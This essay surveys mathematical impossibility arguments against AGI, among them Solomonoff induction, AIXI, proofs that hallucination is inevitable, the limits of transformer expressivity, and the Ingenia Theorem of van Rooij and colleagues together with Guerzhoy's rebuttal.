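Undecidability limits what people can guarantee about AI more than what they can build. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collect dozens of impossibility theorems and conclude that the ones about deduction rule out complete guarantees of security. Yet they assume that "intelligent behavior that can achieve its goals is computable". Undecidability also doesn't stop engineers from proving that a particular program sorts correctly, especially if they wrote it with a proof in mind.

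In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) gives a newer example involving chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow exponentially. Ganguly argues, with only a sketch of a proof, that no program can work out, for all such systems, how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. Human weather forecasters cannot do this either. They estimate their reliability from past errors, and a machine can do the same.

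Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple a string of symbols is, is another uncomputable quantity. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million 0s has very low complexity because a short program can print it. For the results of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself.

Suppose a program K could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A second program could use K to check strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. The second program, including K, might be only 10,000 bits long. It would then print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

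Zhang's intuitive explanation is that finding a short program is different from proving that no shorter one exists, because a shorter candidate may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will eventually print the string. Scientists also look for short explanations, but they don't need the shortest. Physicists use their laws without ever having proved that those laws are the most compact description of the data.

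### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal method of prediction. Suppose someone has observed a sequence of bits *x* and wants to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced *x* and gives shorter programs more weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the defining formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

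M(*x*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>

The sum covers every program *p* that makes a fixed universal machine print something beginning with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(*x* followed by 1) divided by M(*x*).

As a toy example, suppose *x* is 01010 and only three programs print it. One is 5 bits long and prints a 1 next. The other two are 8 and 9 bits long and print a 0 next. Their weights are 1/32, 1/256 and 1/512, or 16/512, 2/512 and 1/512, which add up to an M(*x*) of 19/512. The probability of a 1 is 16/19, or about 84%, and the two longer programs give a 0 the remaining 16%.

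Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that this predictor's probabilities will almost certainly converge to the correct ones if the data come from any computable process, including a random process with computable probabilities. The kind of process doesn't have to be specified in advance.

But no computer can run it. Calculating M(*x*) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print *x*, including programs that have run for a long time and printed nothing. In 1963 Hilary Putnam, who also made the best-known objection to Lucas, argued that no computable method can learn every computable pattern, so a cleverer formula would not avoid the problem. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. If the predictor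 gives a 1 a probability of 70%, the next bit is 0. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it.

People cannot learn every computable pattern either. A good random-number program outputs a computable sequence, but nobody can predict the next bit from the earlier ones.

### Approximating the ideal

A computer can approximate M(*x*) by running every program up to a certain length for a limited number of steps, then adding the weights of those that have printed *x*. Raising both limits can only add programs to the total, so the estimate never falls, and it converges to M(*x*) as the limits grow.

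In the toy example, suppose that the two longer programs print 01010 almost at once, but the 5-bit program takes a million steps. A computer that stops after 1,000 steps finds only the two longer programs. It estimates M(*x*) at 3/512 and assigns a probability of 100% to the next bit being 0. With a limit of two million steps, it also finds the 5-bit program, and the probability of a 1 rises from zero to 84%.

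The estimate of M(*x*) improved steadily, but the prediction stayed badly wrong until it suddenly improved. Sterkenburg shows that this problem is general. A prediction is a ratio of two estimates, so it can get worse before it gets better, and no general method can tell how close it is to the right value. Someone must also decide when to stop calculating and predict. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which will fail on some computable pattern.

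Sterkenburg concludes that no universal method of prediction exists. Even the ideal depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, which determines which programs are short, and two machines can assign very different probabilities to the same sequence. This is a good reason to doubt that Solomonoff solved the philosophical problem of induction, but not to doubt that a machine can predict as well as a person, since people have blind spots too.

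### AIXI and the top of the scale

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as Solomonoff induction combined with planning over an infinite future.

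Hutter's approach also provides a measure of intelligence. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an agent's score is the reward it can expect across all computable environments and tasks, with simpler ones counting more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but no computer can calculate its actions or the measure itself.

The uncomputability of AIXI does not show that human-level intelligence is uncomputable. AGI only has to match people, who do not consider every computable environment before they act. Similarly, chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without playing perfectly. To turn AIXI into an argument against AGI, a sceptic would have to show that people achieve a score that no program can reach, and the definition of AIXI provides no evidence of that.

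### Rabin's argument about theorem proving

Some problems are computable but take far too long to solve. In his 1974 paper "Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence", the computer scientist Michael Rabin argued that theorem proving is one of them. He started with Presburger arithmetic, which has no multiplication and to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. An algorithm can decide every statement in it, but Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that every such algorithm is extremely slow on some statements. For every sufficiently large *n*, some statement of length *n* takes the algorithm more than 2 to the power 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, where *c* is a fixed positive number.

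Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 0.1 and the bound already applies to short statements. The hardest statement with 50 symbols would then take more than about 4 billion steps, which a modern computer can run in seconds. The hardest statement with 100 symbols would take more than about 10<sup>308</sup> steps, which no computer will ever be able to run.

Rabin expected the difficulty to extend well beyond these worst cases. Dean and Naibo quote his warning that proofs of rather short sentences would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impractically long. The theorem shows only that hard statements exist at each large length, not that they are common or that anyone would want to prove them.

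The theorem also gives people no advantage over machines. Fischer and Rabin showed that some true statements of Presburger arithmetic have no proof of reasonable length in any system whose axioms are easy to recognise. A mathematician could not write out the proofs of these statements.

Dean and Naibo defend an updated version of the argument. They reason that finding proofs is a central aim of mathematics, and that the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary statement has a proof is undecidable or intractable in nearly every system that matters. They conclude that AI will not make it substantially easier to settle open questions. They accept that the task is hard for computers "for essentially the same reason it is difficult for humans", so they are not arguing that machines must remain inferior to people.

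Dean and Naibo also raise the main objection themselves, that the questions mathematicians care about may be easier than arbitrary ones. For example, the Lucas–Lehmer test recognises primes of the form 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 much faster than general methods can test arbitrary numbers of that size. Dean and Naibo wrote that it would be "highly germane" if automated methods had resolved a long-standing open question, but in 2024 they knew of no high-profile case. The successes they examined came from what they considered brute-force search, on problems they thought were simpler in logical form than the famous ones. A program settled one of these problems, in combinatorics, in 2016.

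That part of their case no longer holds, because AI systems had settled two of their examples of major open questions, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, by late 2026. No program could have proved the Riemann hypothesis by checking numbers one at a time, because there are infinitely many.

None of this contradicts the worst-case theorems, which don't determine how hard any particular theorem is to prove. A program that lists all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. Undecidability means only that there is no general way to tell, while the search is running, whether it will succeed. In practice the obstacle is the number of possible proofs, and a prover with good heuristics can skip nearly all of them. Worst-case bounds don't measure how much searching those heuristics can save on the problems mathematicians choose.

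### The claim that some error is unavoidable

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can eliminate it. They treat a model as a function that gives an answer to every question, and the truth as another such function. By their definition, a model hallucinates if its answer differs from the true one on even one question.

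Their proof uses a diagonal argument, the technique with which Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models and the questions, then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the table could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
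|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. Xu and colleagues can also make every model wrong on infinitely many questions by choosing the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models listed so far.

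The proof is valid, but its "truth" is an artificial function that Xu and colleagues built to disagree with the models, with no connection to geography or medicine. That function is itself computable, so some other program gets every answer right. Xu and colleagues have shown that no single program can master every computable task. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and acknowledges that it presupposes a truth defined outside the set of models.

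The same argument applies to people. If the truth is defined as the opposite of whatever a particular person would answer to each question, that person is always wrong. Xu and colleagues also name more natural tasks on which current models must fail, such as listing all strings of a given length made from two letters. A person would fail too, since there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> such strings with 100 letters.

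Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that an infinite number of errors can still be rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from 21 onwards makes infinitely many mistakes, but users will encounter a mistake less than once in a million questions.

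Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of error arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises the training answers. It assumes that those answers are all acceptable and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. They don't recommend the method, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They argue that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm, and that the diagonal argument doesn't explain it.

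Xu and colleagues concede that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their main theorem doesn't cover models with outside help such as search engines and databases. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that a program that must answer yes or no to every question in an undecidable domain will sometimes be wrong. If it can also say "I don't know", it can avoid all errors, but only by leaving unanswered some questions that have definite answers.

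No program that always responds can output "yes" for every theorem of Peano arithmetic and "no" for every statement that Peano arithmetic refutes. A program could do this by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time, if it were allowed to run forever on statements that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. But no program can determine in every case when to give up the search. Mathematicians don't always know when to give up either, and they correctly answered "I don't know" about the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

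The impossibility claim about hallucination in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) doesn't rest on uncomputable problems. The paper models a language model's components as bidders competing to shape an answer. Under certain conditions, such as when the components contest the same fact, no way of combining their contributions can satisfy four desirable properties at once, including truthfulness and not creating unjustified confidence. But an answer given with unjustified confidence may still be correct, and Karpowicz states that the result doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail.

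Karpowicz also describes a statistical result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who showed that if a model's confidence matches its accuracy, its rate of hallucination is at least roughly the share of facts that appeared only once in its training data. This could explain why a model invents an obscure person's birthday, which the diagonal argument cannot explain. The result is a limit on learning from a particular body of text, and people also misremember things they have come across only once.

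### What transformers can compute

Other theorems concern only the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to process but adds no layers, so the number of consecutive steps in one pass stays the same.

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that must answer in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of simple gates, including gates that detect whether most of their inputs are 1. Computer scientists believe, but had not proved as of August 2026, that many problems with fast algorithms lie outside this class because they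 require too many steps in sequence.

The limit changes when a model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, which researchers call chain of thought. For a question of length *n*, Kolaitis and Sengupta report the following results, which rest on slightly different technical assumptions:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
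| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

In the proof of the last result, the written steps replace a Turing machine's tape. At each step, the transformer writes down which symbol the machine would put on the tape and which way the head would move. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote. Suppose the machine writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The head is back on the second square, where the machine last wrote B, so the transformer reads B.

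A proof that transformers cannot do something in a single pass doesn't apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps. Similarly, most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers at a glance, but they can do it with pencil and paper. However, no design can solve the halting problem, not even a transformer with unlimited steps.

Real models can read back only a limited amount of text, just as real computers have limited memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that this limit needs to grow only with the memory a task requires, not with the number of steps. A model with a modest limit could therefore carry out a very long calculation that never needs much memory.

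These theorems show that a transformer with the right internal numbers exists, but not that training will find those numbers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Jiang and colleagues that partly addresses this gap. For some transformers that can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised learning procedure would learn the right behaviour from all the examples up to a certain length. Actual training uses a small sample and a cruder procedure, and Kolaitis and Sengupta consider connecting the theorems with the behaviour of trained models a central challenge.

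## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove mathematically that learning to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour is intractable. They argue that a program with human-level intelligence may exist, but that people hoping to reach AGI through machine learning would be unable to find it.

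Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they don't deny that some algorithm could do what people do. They argue that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time or data, and conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", which looks like a human mind but isn't one.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The argument begins with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than real engineers. Dr. Ingenia's training data contain no errors, noise or sampling bias, whereas real training data come mostly from the internet and have lost much of their context. Each item in Dr. Ingenia's data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and new pairs are always available. Dr. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

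Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. Its formal version has these parts:

- A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and a behaviour is a string of *m* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours.
- *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation *s*.
- *D* is the distribution from which the pairs of situations and behaviours come.
- *K* is the maximum length of the program, which represents the memory available to store it.

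Given *K* and a way of sampling from *D*, Dr. Ingenia must find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm *A*. With a probability of at least δ(*n*), this algorithm must satisfy

Pr<sub>*s*∼*D*</sub>[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the algorithm does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. The margins δ and ε can be tiny, but they must not shrink faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*.

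Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, 32 of which are human-like in any given situation. Picking at random then succeeds 3.125% of the time. If situations are *n* = 100 bits long and both margins are 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, or 0.01%, the algorithm has to succeed only 3.135% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia has to find such an algorithm in one attempt out of 10,000.

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable algorithm exists, and their result holds even if that algorithm runs quickly. The difficulty is therefore in finding it. They reason that if the search is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

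### A perfect rule or none

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit *k*. They promise that one of two things is true:

- A fast program no longer than *k* predicts every label correctly.
- No program of that length predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss, however long it runs.

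The problem is to work out which is true. In the second case, "noticeably" means that no program is right with a probability above 1/2 + (1/2)<sup>*n*<sup>1−*c*</sup></sup>, where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *c* is 0.5 and the strings have 10,000 bits, the advantage over a coin toss is at most 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>.

In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different. The perfect programs in his proof use a simple rule that adds up the bits in certain positions and gives the label 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose the strings have four bits, and 1000 and 0010 have the label 1, while 0100 and 0001 have the label 0. The rule must then add up the first and third bits, so 1110 has a total of 2 and gets the label 0.

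Longer strings need more examples, but Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, easily finds a rule that fits. Determining whether a much shorter program would do the same job is NP-hard. For 1,000-bit strings, listing which positions the rule uses takes 1,000 bits, one for each position. If the rule uses every third position, a far shorter description is possible, but there may be no such pattern.

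### From one problem to the other

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction. They show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose a fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 50%.
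3. Run the learning method on samples from this instance to obtain a program.
4. Test the program on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the program with the best score.
6. If its score is clearly above 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

Suppose that, if a perfect program exists, each attempt at learning has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a program that predicts 51% of the labels correctly. The probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is then about 1 in 23,000. A million fresh samples are enough to distinguish 51% from 50% reliably. If no short program can beat a coin toss, the learning method can't produce one that does, so a wrong answer is extremely unlikely.

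If the learning method is fast, the whole procedure is too, so it would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues take that to be impossible. They call the result the Ingenia Theorem.

The theorem depends on the unproved assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved by any fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices and occasionally makes mistakes. Computer scientists write this as NP ⊄ BPP, and most of them believe it. Assuming P ≠ NP is not quite enough, because both Hirahara's proof and this procedure use random choices. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, still treats P ≠ NP as a conjecture. It also points out that AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits people expected from P = NP, while leaving encryption intact.

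### How much depends on the size limit

Hirahara's hard cases depend on the size limit *K*. In the example with 1,000-bit strings, a program with room for the full list of positions could predict the labels, and Gaussian elimination would quickly find such a program. The result still holds if the limit is somewhat higher, but not if it is high enough to fit the whole list.

Van Rooij and colleagues note that Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory and so work with a larger *K*. But with enough memory, the cases used in their proof become easy. AI developers also don't need a program close to the shortest possible, since their models already contain billions of numbers.

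This doesn't make every pattern learnable. Hirahara notes that if certain cryptographic methods are secure, learning is hard even without a tight size limit. But he also describes a fundamental obstacle to proving this from NP-hardness. An Ingenia Theorem for programs of any practical size would therefore need a different proof and a stronger assumption.

### The same proof about photographs

The main objection, made by Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that the proof uses no facts about human beings. It requires only that a computer can draw samples from *D* in polynomial time. Every step still works if "situation" is replaced with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label". The proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, but a neural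 network did so in 2012.

Guerzhoy sees three possible explanations. The formal problem may not capture what it means for a task to be intractable, the proof may be flawed, or engineers may have succeeded at ImageNet even though it is intractable. To show how implausible the last explanation is, he applies the same substitution to a task nobody would call intractable, telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

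He traces the problem to the symbol *D*, which van Rooij and colleagues use with two meanings. When they introduce AI-by-Learning, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In their proof, *D* is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, and their appendix requires a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution".

If *D* means human behaviour, step 2 of the proof fails, because a method for learning human behaviour might be useless on Hirahara's bit strings. If *D* can be any distribution, the proof works, but the problem is no longer specific to AI. The theorem then shows only that some patterns with fast programs are impossible to learn quickly, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

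The theorem establishes that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. To support their conclusion about AI, van Rooij and colleagues need to show that every fast method fails on one particular distribution, that of human behaviour. The theorem doesn't show this, because the distribution on which a method fails may differ from one method to the next.

Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make the problem easier, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the first effect outweighs the second. This criticism seems decisive, though it doesn't prove that AGI is possible, as Guerzhoy acknowledges.

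### Brightness and a secret key

Two ways of labelling the same images show how different these distributions can be. In the first, the label is 1 if the image's average brightness is above 128. In the second, someone chooses a secret 128-bit key and feeds each image and the key into a cryptographic function. The label is the first bit of the output.

| | Brightness | Secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Can a computer produce examples quickly? | Yes | Yes |
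| Does a short, fast program get every label right? | Yes | Yes |
| What does a slight change to one pixel do? | Almost never changes the label | Changes the label about half the time |
| Can a machine learn the rule from examples? | Easily | Not by any known method |

If the function is well designed, the best known way to predict the second set of labels is to search for the key. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible keys, so a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The forum post *The subset parity learning problem* describes a similar result as a guessing game. One player secretly writes down a suitably random circuit, and the other tries to work out what it does from examples. Given a standard assumption in complexity theory, the other player can't do this reliably from a feasible number of examples.

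Both tasks fit the formal definition of AI-by-Learning, so a method required to work on every distribution would also have to break the cipher. A machine could have human-level intelligence without being able to break it, because people can't do it either.

Human behaviour is not random in this way. Guerzhoy mentions chess, where people's moves follow the rules, and natural images, which have structure at several scales. It is an open question whether all of this structure can be learned, but van Rooij and colleagues' definition includes none of it.

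### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does well on every problem. Suppose there are four possible inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each labelled 0 or 1. There are then 16 rules for assigning the labels. A learner has seen that 00 and 01 are labelled 0 and 10 is labelled 1. Two rules fit these examples, one that labels 11 as 0 and one that labels it as 1.

If all 16 rules are equally likely, nothing in the examples favours either answer. Every learner, whether it uses a neural network or tosses a coin, then predicts the missing label correctly half the time on average. The general theorems extend this result to larger sets of inputs and labels. A method that does better than average on some rules must do worse on others.

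To predict a label for 11, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a preference that doesn't come from the examples. A learner that favors rules based on a single bit will predict 1, because the first bit accounts for all three labels. A learner that is built to treat the label 1 as rare will predict 0. Which bias is better depends on the patterns that actually occur.

Convolutional neural networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, have a bias that suits photographs. They apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so a network that has learned to recognize an edge in one corner can recognize it in the others without new examples. This helps with photographs because objects look much the same wherever they appear, but it would not help with the secret key.

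Guerzhoy concedes that people may never find a good bias for AGI. But a proof that AGI is unlearnable would have to show that no such bias exists, and nobody has done that. Because Dr. Ingenia can use any method, the theorem covers methods with every possible bias, but it shows only that each fails in some case, which doesn't rule out a bias that works for AGI.

Children are evidence that a suitable bias exists, since they learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the mind computes, so a child's way of learning should count as one of the methods available to Dr. Ingenia. If their theorem covered human behaviour, it would apply to children too. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution has built much of the necessary knowledge into a child's brain. But engineers can also build knowledge into a learning method, even if they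 don't yet know what to include.

### What a repaired proof would need

To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. They could then try to turn a problem already known to be hard into one about that behaviour. They would have to show that human beings could produce the resulting distributions. The present proof requires only that a computer can sample them quickly, and Guerzhoy notes that even strings of gibberish no person would write meet that condition.

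According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that the fast-sampling condition is significant because it means the theorem doesn't cover completely arbitrary distributions. This is true, but the condition still allows the secret-key example. Guerzhoy says that a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary in some interesting way would be highly interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't offer one.

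Complexity theory is also difficult to apply to a single distribution. Suppose *D* is exactly the behaviour of present-day humanity. Van Rooij and colleagues guarantee that a suitable program exists, so one "learning method" is to ignore the data and print that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it would be fast, and Dr. Ingenia has access to every method, so the task would formally be easy. To avoid this problem, a proof would have to cover a large family of human-like distributions, perhaps one for every possible person or culture, and show that no single method could work for all of them.

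Another possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms. Given enough time, someone with pen and paper could calculate a cryptographic function, so human behaviour includes the outputs of such functions. If a machine can't learn to predict those outputs, the argument goes, it can't learn human behaviour.

Guerzhoy has two main replies. First, people have limited working memory and usually have to write down intermediate steps. Learning may become much easier if the training data include those steps, and the problem may become unnatural if they don't. He gives the example of a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random secret key as long as the message. Nobody can predict the encrypted text without the key, but nothing interesting about intelligence follows from that.

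Second, people may carry out only known algorithms or close variants of them. If the training data contained code for all of these, a machine could probably learn them. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has written code that reproduces human behaviour in general, but the complicated calculations that would make that behaviour hard to predict probably do exist as code.

This repair has a further problem, because van Rooij and colleagues set a low standard for success. Suppose one situation in 1,000 involves a secret calculation, and a machine always gets those wrong but acts like a person in 90% of the others. It would still act like a person in 89.9% of all situations. A few unlearnable behaviours therefore can't make the whole distribution unlearnable. Someone could require success on those behaviours alone, but Guerzhoy says they would have to explain why that narrower problem is interesting.

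### How van Rooij and colleagues explain AI's successes

Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion seems to conflict with everyday experience of AI. They answer that engineers always use a fast procedure or stop a slow one early, so the resulting systems can't have solved the problem. They expect even an impressive-looking system to be "wrong in exponentially many situations", and cite cases where stricter tests exposed differences that earlier tests had missed. In their view, anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough".

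Stricter tests are a good idea, but the argument depends on the theorem applying to human behaviour, which is the point in dispute. The argument also makes the claim hard to refute, because its proponents can attribute any success to a weak test.

Errors can be "exponentially many" and still rare, as with hallucinations. A system that was wrong about one in 1,000 of all 100-bit strings would make more than 10<sup>27</sup> errors.

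Current systems seem to meet the theorem's low standard, at least for written conversation. A paragraph typed at random is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so a language model that gives a sensible reply only one time in ten beats chance by almost 10 percentage points. Van Rooij and colleagues could object that performance will collapse as situations become more complex. That prediction is reasonable to test, but the theorem doesn't establish it for human behaviour.

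They also argue that building a mind piece by piece won't help. If engineers could quickly learn separate models of language, reasoning and perception and quickly combine them, they would have a fast way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out. So either learning some of the pieces or combining them must be intractable. This follows if the theorem applies to the whole of human behaviour, so it depends on the same disputed step.

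Their case against inevitability is stronger. Claiming that a search is bound to succeed requires a procedure guaranteed to find the answer in a reasonable time, and no AI company has published one for AGI. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But people often succeed without such a procedure, as mathematicians do when they find proofs.

### Explaining minds without building them

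Van Rooij and colleagues use the theorem as part of a wider argument about how to study the mind. They want to use ideas from computing to test theories of cognition, for instance by checking whether a brain could realistically carry out the process a theory describes in the time available. They oppose what they call "makeism", the view that computers can recreate cognition and that recreating it is enough to explain it. Some makeists also believe that recreating cognition is the only way to explain it.

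Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij develop this criticism in *Modern Alchemy* using the history of porcelain. European craftsmen spent centuries trying to copy the Chinese material before Johann Böttger, an alchemist, produced true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. In 1794 Josiah Spode developed bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones. Guest and colleagues describe this work as a search through combinations of ingredients and methods. They argue that cognitive scientists who treat the mind as a computer can't also study it this way, because different programs can produce the same behaviour, so matching the behaviour doesn't reveal which program the brain uses.

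This is a serious objection to treating a language model as a theory of the brain, and it resembles Chomsky's complaint that a successful program may explain nothing. But the porcelain example is encouraging for engineers. Thirty ingredients can form more than a billion combinations, and Böttger succeeded without trying them all. Spode also made excellent cups with a different recipe, and if many programs can likewise behave like a person, engineers need to find only one.

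In 2026 van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, restated the conclusion that AI systems can't realistically scale up to human cognition. They again called the systems decoys and argued that careful tests, or even common-sense questions, can expose them. They mainly warned psychologists that psychology has weak theoretical foundations and that AI researchers have a history of mistaking the things they build for theories of the mind, or for minds. In a statement from Radboud University, where both researchers work, van Rooij said that good science is slow and that scientists can't use AI as "a cheat code". This advice doesn't depend on the theorem, since psychologists could follow it even if engineers built AGI.

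Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original proof. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he credited van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, which allowed him to find the flaw. He expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves it possible.

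Guerzhoy also argues that evolution is a problem for people who believe both that the mind is physical and that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, because evolution has already produced it. If the task is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP. A less drastic option is to conclude that this particular task was never intractable.

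Van Rooij and colleagues write that there is no way to "proceduralise or automate" the creation of minds, but evolution created minds without anyone directing it. Evolution is not a direct counterexample to their Ingenia Theorem, since it didn't learn from samples of human behaviour. It also took billions of years, so it doesn't show that engineers can do the same quickly.

### Other routes to AGI

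Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to learning to imitate people. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ability, and a machine can match human ability without behaving as people do. For example, a chess program that finds moves no person would consider may fail a test of human-likeness but can still beat every human player.

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without records of human games. Developers now also train language models by trial and error. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that newer models combine this training with advanced reasoning. It describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem, Erdős Problem #1196. The model supplied the main logical breakthrough, and leading mathematicians checked the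 result. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model could not have been copying a known solution.

These models still learn a great deal from human writing before they begin trial and error. But they don't have to reproduce the distribution of human behaviour to succeed, because their training can reward correct answers whether or not a person would have given them. This kind of training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in chess and much of mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as comforting a friend or judging a novel, where developers have no comparable test and usually have to rely on people's opinions.

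## Landgrebe and Smith: brains as systems that cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a program with human-like intelligence may exist, but argue that nobody could find it by learning from data. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further and argue that nobody could obtain such a program by any method. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition 2025), they conclude that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) restates the argument and replies to objections.

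The argument has four steps:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can construct a mathematical model of such a system that is good enough to reproduce its behaviour.
4. So no computer can be as intelligent as a person.

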